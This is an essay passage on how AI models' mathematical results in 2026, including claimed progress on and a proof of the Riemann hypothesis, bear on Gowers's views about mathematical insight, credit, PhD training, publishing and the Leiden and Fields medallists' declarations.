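Roman Sauer's reaction, in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), shows how hard it is to apply Gowers's distinction. Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a geometric space with a related object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems mix over time. OpenAI's model used this trick in two solutions that Sauer called "deeply creative", to problems that he thought could hardly be further apart. The trick was in the literature, as Gowers would have expected, but seeing that it would work in two such different places is close to what he meant by a nose. The model may instead have tried it along with a great many others, and the finished papers don't show which happened.

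Goldberg (2026), in *Mathematics and AI*, gave more weight to knowledge. She thought a key ingredient was that the models have taken in all past mathematics, which no person can do. But she also reported that, with a single prompt, the models could now solve some problems she had failed to solve herself.

The Riemann hypothesis is a harder test, because people had long thought it needed new ideas. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that every zero, apart from some well-understood ones, has real part 1/2. While the problem was still open, the mathematician Daniel Litt counted it among those requiring new ideas of a kind models had shown no sign of producing, according to Bain Capital Ventures' *'Begin Proof' with Daniel Litt*.

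An attempt on the Riemann hypothesis by Anthropic's model Claude that August fitted Gowers's picture well. Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but it raised the proportion of zeros known to have real part 1/2 to at least 67.2 per cent. Scientific American reported that Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 copies of itself vet its approaches. The number theorist James Maynard saw "no pathway" from these approaches to the hypothesis itself. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found*, the transcript of one copy's work on the zeta function, hints at something more selective. That copy was told to develop a particular idea, decided that the idea led nowhere, and then used the same mathematical object in a way that its instructions had not suggested.

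In October OpenAI's model proved that no zero has real part above 7/8. Until then, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a narrowing region at the edge, not from a strip of fixed width. Tim Santens, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, had considered this result "complete science fiction". Like the cap-set proof, it far surpassed earlier bounds, and other papers soon built on it. The method seems less surprising. Leech and colleagues note that although the paper introduces a new sieve, a tool for filtering whole numbers, it describes its contribution as making two existing methods work together.

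Six weeks later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had expected a solution around 2035, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

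In an account quoted by Mowshowitz, Alpöge credits both himself and Claude with ideas. The argument is based on one that Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler analogue of the hypothesis. Stepanov's argument relies on functions that vanish to a high order at certain points, which have no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge saw how to combine two ideas that worked in a toy version of the problem, and guided Claude to the right setting for the real one. Claude then proposed imitating Stepanov's high-order vanishing with a chain of operations called theta lifts, whose length grows like the square root of the size of the numbers involved. Alpöge expected that suggestion alone to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

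So a person still chose the direction, which is where an instinct for promising ideas matters most. But Alpöge describes tens of moments when Claude left him in awe, and these are hard to explain as standard techniques that happened to work. He works for the company that makes Claude, but by praising it he was also giving away much of the credit for the most famous proof of the century.

In his last published comment on these abilities before the October release, Gowers conceded that LLMs could do without his group's insights. That leaves open whether they have a nose of their own or manage without one. His cap-set test cannot yet settle this for the Riemann proof, because it requires people to understand the method well enough to find it natural in hindsight. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", as Romero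 (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Alpöge expects others to simplify it enormously.

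## What does he expect for mathematicians, and why does he think mathematics is worth doing?

Supervisors used to start PhD students on gentle open problems like those in Nathanson's paper on sumsets, because solving one is very encouraging. In his May 2026 post, Gowers concluded that they can no longer do this, because LLMs can solve such problems too. He wrote that a newcomer's result must now be something LLMs can't prove, as well as being new and interesting to at least one person.

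He softened this a little by noting that students can use LLMs too, so they only need to prove, with an LLM's help, something it could not have proved alone. But this gets harder with every new model. Someone who starts a PhD in the autumn of 2026 will finish in 2029 at the earliest, and Gowers guessed that by then mathematical research would have "changed out of all recognition". A student choosing a topic now has to guess what LLMs will still be unable to do in three years.

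Others would change what a thesis is assessed on instead of raising the standard. Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, propose that a thesis need not contain the first proof of anything, and that its originality could lie in its questions or in the connections it makes. They also describe a small research group for beginners, in which the students and a professor think about a problem together and take notes. The professor asks an AI to respond to the notes, and the students divide up the response and check it. *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) similarly argues that a PhD should develop "intellectual agency", which includes technical competence, judgement and understanding. Under these proposals students would not have to compete with AI, but examiners would have to judge whether a synthesis is original and whether the student understands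 it, which is less clear-cut than whether a proof is correct. Etingof and Gerovitch therefore want more oral examinations.

Gowers also had no obvious place to publish ChatGPT's sumset proof. He didn't think it was slop, since a journal would have published it if a person had found it. But he saw no point in sending it to one, because anyone could read it online and nobody needed the credit, apart from Rajagopal for his framework. He suggested a separate repository for results produced by AI. Moderators would accept a result only if a mathematician had certified it or, better still, a proof assistant had checked it, and perhaps only if it answered a question from a paper written by a person. He worried about how much work this would create for the moderators, and saw obvious dangers in having AI do it instead.

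Checking soon became easier. Gowers reported in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration* that by July he had used an AI system called Aristotle to translate a complicated paper into Lean without needing to know any Lean. The condition about human questions may matter more in the long run, because a formal check doesn't show whether anyone wanted the theorem. *Hostages* (2026) also favours public repositories, with results written up in careful human language, and questions whether mathematicians can keep building careers on refereed articles. According to Avigad's *The Future of Mathematics* (2026), AI-generated content was overwhelming journals and preprint servers by November.

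### Names on theorems

People considering research sometimes email Gowers to ask whether it still makes sense. In May he answered that struggling with a problem still had a great deal of value, but that mathematicians might not be able to attach their names to theorems for much longer. He added that anyone hoping for "some kind of immortality" should understand that it might soon be unavailable to everybody.

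Gowers asked readers to imagine a mathematician who solves a major problem in a long exchange with an LLM. The mathematician gives useful guidance, but the LLM produces the main ideas and does all the technical work. He didn't think we would regard this as a major achievement by the mathematician.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November came close to his example, though Alpöge contributed ideas to it as well as guidance. One headline credited the solution to "an Anthropic mathematician", but mathematicians may not end up agreeing.

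Tao describes the change as a move from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance", according to Brune and van Erven (2026) in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*. Journals, careers and prizes developed when proofs of hard results were rare and took great effort. Etingof and Gerovitch call the resulting system an "ownership culture", in which mathematicians compete to be first and use their publications to win jobs and prizes. They think AI has made this culture unsustainable, and that mathematics may be better off once egos matter less.

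They seem to disagree with Gowers about what should replace it. They would value a theorem proved with heavy AI help as much as one proved without it, whereas he would give little credit to the person who guided the AI. The difference may be small in practice, because they want hiring committees to judge mathematicians through talks and long conversations and to ignore where their theorems came from.

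### An education or a career?

If mathematicians can no longer hope for fame, they need another reason to spend years on hard problems. Gowers thought solving a problem could be very satisfying even if somebody already knew the answer, but he didn't consider that enough. His better reason was that solving hard problems gives you insight into problem-solving that you don't get from reading other people's solutions. He expected this to make people better at solving problems with AI, just as good programmers get more out of AI coding tools and people who can do arithmetic are more likely to notice when a calculator's answer looks wrong. He added that the skill transfers well to other kinds of work.

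In his September post Gowers gave an example of how much one can learn from failing. When he was about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which implies that two positive cubes never add up to a cube. As he reconstructs it, he decided to start by showing that the difference between two neighbouring cubes is never a cube. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have differences 7, 19, 37 and 61. He then took the differences of those numbers, 12, 18 and 24, and noticed that they go up by 6 each time. Experimenting further, he found that if you start with nth powers and keep taking differences, you always end up with the same number repeated, 1 × 2 × … × n. He never proved Fermat's Last Theorem this way, but when his teachers later reached difference sequences he understood them much better than he would have otherwise.

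The story is good evidence that people learn by struggling, but the problem didn't have to be unsolved for that to happen. Euler had settled the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier, and Gowers learned just as much because he didn't know this. A university could give its students the same benefit by setting them old problems and hiding the solutions.

The case he made in May supports an education in mathematics, and perhaps a PhD, better than it supports a career. Most of the benefits he described come from applying mathematical skill to other things. His comparison with calculators even counts against a career, since understanding arithmetic is still useful but nobody now earns a living by doing sums.

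The case also assumes that AI will keep needing skilled human partners. In July Gowers wrote that LLMs would eventually be better than people at every aspect of solving problems, and probably at posing them and building theories too. He thought this might happen within two or three years, but he didn't rule out people "getting lucky" and doing interesting mathematics with AI for quite a bit longer. If it does happen that soon, a student who starts in 2026 could finish at about the time AI no longer needs human guidance.

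A young mathematician quoted in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) wonders how a hiring committee will recognise a smart candidate if an AI can replicate the candidate's papers, and why a university should hire new postdocs or professors at all. *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026) answers that universities will want people with intellectual agency who have added to human understanding and can communicate mathematics well, including mathematics created by AI. It calls this prediction the "Hiring Value Theorem" and says that future hiring seasons will show whether it is right.

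Etingof and Gerovitch give more mundane reasons to expect jobs to survive. Universities change slowly, students will probably still want human teachers, and donors have endowed some posts specifically for academic mathematics, so universities generally can't use the money for anything else. These are reasons to think some mathematicians will keep their salaries, whether or not their research is still worth doing.

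### The Leiden Declaration

In September 2025 Gowers went to a workshop at the Lorentz Center in Leiden, where about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and others discussed the mechanisation of mathematics. A smaller group then spent eight months writing the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which appeared on 2 June 2026. According to its website, the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it.

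The declaration asks mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, take full responsibility for what they publish, track down and credit the human work behind a result, and never treat a machine as an author. It asks professional organisations to insist on peer review, to oppose the use of papers as training data without consent, and to support research laboratories that are independent of industry. It asks governments to regulate AI companies and to consult experts instead of relying on press releases.

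By 26 July more than 3,000 people had signed the declaration. In his post that day, Gowers explained why he had not. He was very glad that it existed and agreed with most of it, but in several places it expressed more confidence than he had.

One such place was its insistence that credit belongs to humans. He asked how that could apply to the unit distance conjecture. People had explained the solution beautifully, and OpenAI's model had relied on deep mathematics that people had produced. But nobody had credited a human with the solution itself, and he thought nobody should.

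He was also unsure what right an author loses when a company trains a model on a paper. Mathematicians are usually delighted when people learn from their work, so anyone who objects to a machine doing the same needs a further reason. He could imagine some, such as a fear that mathematical ability will turn into more dangerous kinds of reasoning. As for peer review, he has long disliked the journal system and would see a benefit if a flood of AI-generated papers made it unsustainable, provided something better organised than a free-for-all replaced it.

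Gowers asked whether mathematicians should resist a future in which an AI reads the literature, solves the open problems it finds there, has its solutions formally checked, and explains them in as much detail as anyone wants, and if so, why. He thought it would take much of the fun out of the subject, and he would be sad to lose a way of life that had sustained him for forty years. But he found it hard to argue that everyone should do mathematics the slow way because a tiny fraction of the world's population enjoys it. He wrote that people might get used to theorems without owners, as they have got used to stars that aren't named after astronomers.

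Twice that year, GPT-5.6 Pro had solved, at the first attempt, a problem that Gowers liked very much and had thought hard about with younger collaborators. He was quite pleased to see the problems solved, but the experience felt "very strange and not particularly pleasant". He would have preferred slower progress but saw no practical way to bring it about.

### The fear for mathematical culture

He worried most that mathematicians might disappear as a community. He imagined a pandemic that killed every mathematician and nobody else, in a world without AI. The books and papers would survive, but nobody would know what to do with them, and reviving the subject would take decades. Something similar could happen if AI left people with no reason to spend years becoming experts. The literature would be far larger than today's, but no group of people would share an understanding of any part of it.

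This is a better argument for careers than the one he gave in May, because a few years of training aren't enough to preserve that kind of expertise. Some people have to spend their lives on it and pass it on. Etingof and Gerovitch similarly compare mathematicians to a fire brigade, because society can't create experts overnight when it needs them, and experts stay sharp only by practising.

Both comparisons are weaker if AI becomes as good as Gowers expects. A fire brigade is worth paying for because somebody has to put out fires, but it is not obvious which mathematical emergencies would still require people. The survivors of his pandemic would have a much easier time if they could ask an LLM to explain the old papers. But the world would certainly be missing what Gowers called mathematics as a collective endeavour, in which people understand the same things and enjoy discussing them.

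To protect it, Gowers would change what mathematicians get credit for. If one person got an LLM to solve an important problem with a single prompt, and another digested the solution and explained it so that other mathematicians could learn from it, he would give most of the credit to the second person. He thought this credit would feel less like admiration for talent or speed and more like the gratitude one feels to someone who wrote a beautiful textbook.

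Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematical videos, has worked out a similar proposal in more detail. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) asks universities to reward "motivated explanations" as they have rewarded proofs of open problems. A proof can begin with a definition that seems to come from nowhere, but a motivated explanation introduces a new idea only after the reader has seen the problem it is meant to solve. It often helps to start with a natural idea that doesn't quite work. Sanderson admits that no program will ever be able to check such explanations the way Lean checks proofs. But a reader can at least judge whether it is clear where each new idea came from.

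One of Sanderson's best examples is the *Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, a large collection of such explanations that Gowers edited. Gowers estimates that it took about half his working time for some five years, and he has said that winning a Fields Medal made him feel freer to take on such a project. Sanderson thinks it's a shame that anyone would need a Fields Medal to justify spending time on such a valuable book.

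Gowers doubted that explanation would remain a human speciality. He wrote that whenever someone suggests a future role for people, a pessimistic side of him asks why AI wouldn't be able to do it. He saw no reason why "ChatGPT 8.2" shouldn't chat with you about your tastes and then write the ideal textbook for you. His own database of motivated proofs, which its funder hopes will help to train AI models, could help make that happen sooner.

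### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September 2026, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration in which they argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating its famous problems as a benchmark. The declaration came out of a week of discussions. Tao (2026), one of the 25, posted it as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* and regretted that they had not had time to consult more widely.

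In their account, mathematicians use famous problems to measure how well they understand a subject. A solution used to be a sure sign of new insight. Other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying it, until a student could learn it from a textbook. Solving problems was therefore "only a tool and proxy" for the goal of understanding. If AI companies mass-produce solutions faster than anyone can absorb them, solving problems no longer serves that goal and may even undermine it. New ideas would lack the people who normally develop them and pass them on.

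Gowers agreed that mathematics was facing a crisis, though he analysed it slightly differently. He also agreed that people learn a lot from problems they fail to solve, which is why he told the story about Fermat's Last Theorem. His main reason for not signing was that he didn't fully accept the claim about proxies. About 25 years earlier, in his essay "The Two Cultures of Mathematics", he had described a spectrum from mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems, and value understanding because it helps them do so, to those who mainly want to understand, and value problems because they lead to understanding. He thought it had been good for mathematics to have people all along this spectrum, and he didn't want to tell many of them, himself included, that their temperament was wrong.

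This is hard to dispute as a description of what drives mathematicians, but it makes the outlook worse for people like Gowers, who mainly want to solve problems. They lose the chance to solve a problem if an AI solves it first, while people who mainly want to understand the mathematics can still do so by studying the AI's proof.

He suspected that most of the signatories cared less about what individuals understand than about what mathematicians understand collectively. If so, their concern is close to the fear he had described in July. He stressed that he wasn't joining an opposing camp and that he worried about a bitter split among mathematicians. He also disclosed that he knows people in OpenAI's mathematics group, has had early access to some of its models, typically a few days before release, and gets free use of its Pro models once they are out, but that the company has never paid him.

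Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains replies to the declaration from two other critics. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich, completely agreed that understanding matters more than results, but pointed out that universities have always hired people based on their lists of papers. He found it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for being good at producing it. Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, replied that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested, and that understanding is in some sense a luxury.

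Calegari doubts that solving a field's central problems would complete the field. He thinks these problems only mark the current limits of our understanding. He writes that even if OpenAI had solved every problem in the Langlands program, it would not have "solved number theory", just as the periodic table did not solve chemistry.

But he also gives an example of how a field can suffer from its own success even when AI isn't involved. In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein announced a plan to classify the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About a decade later he declared the classification complete, somewhat prematurely, and most mathematicians moved on, although plenty of rich questions remained. Calegari wants mathematicians to return to newly solved areas and look for lines of inquiry that everyone skipped, and he wants departments to hire the people who do. He argues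 that mathematicians can decide whom they hire, even though they have little control over trillion-dollar companies.
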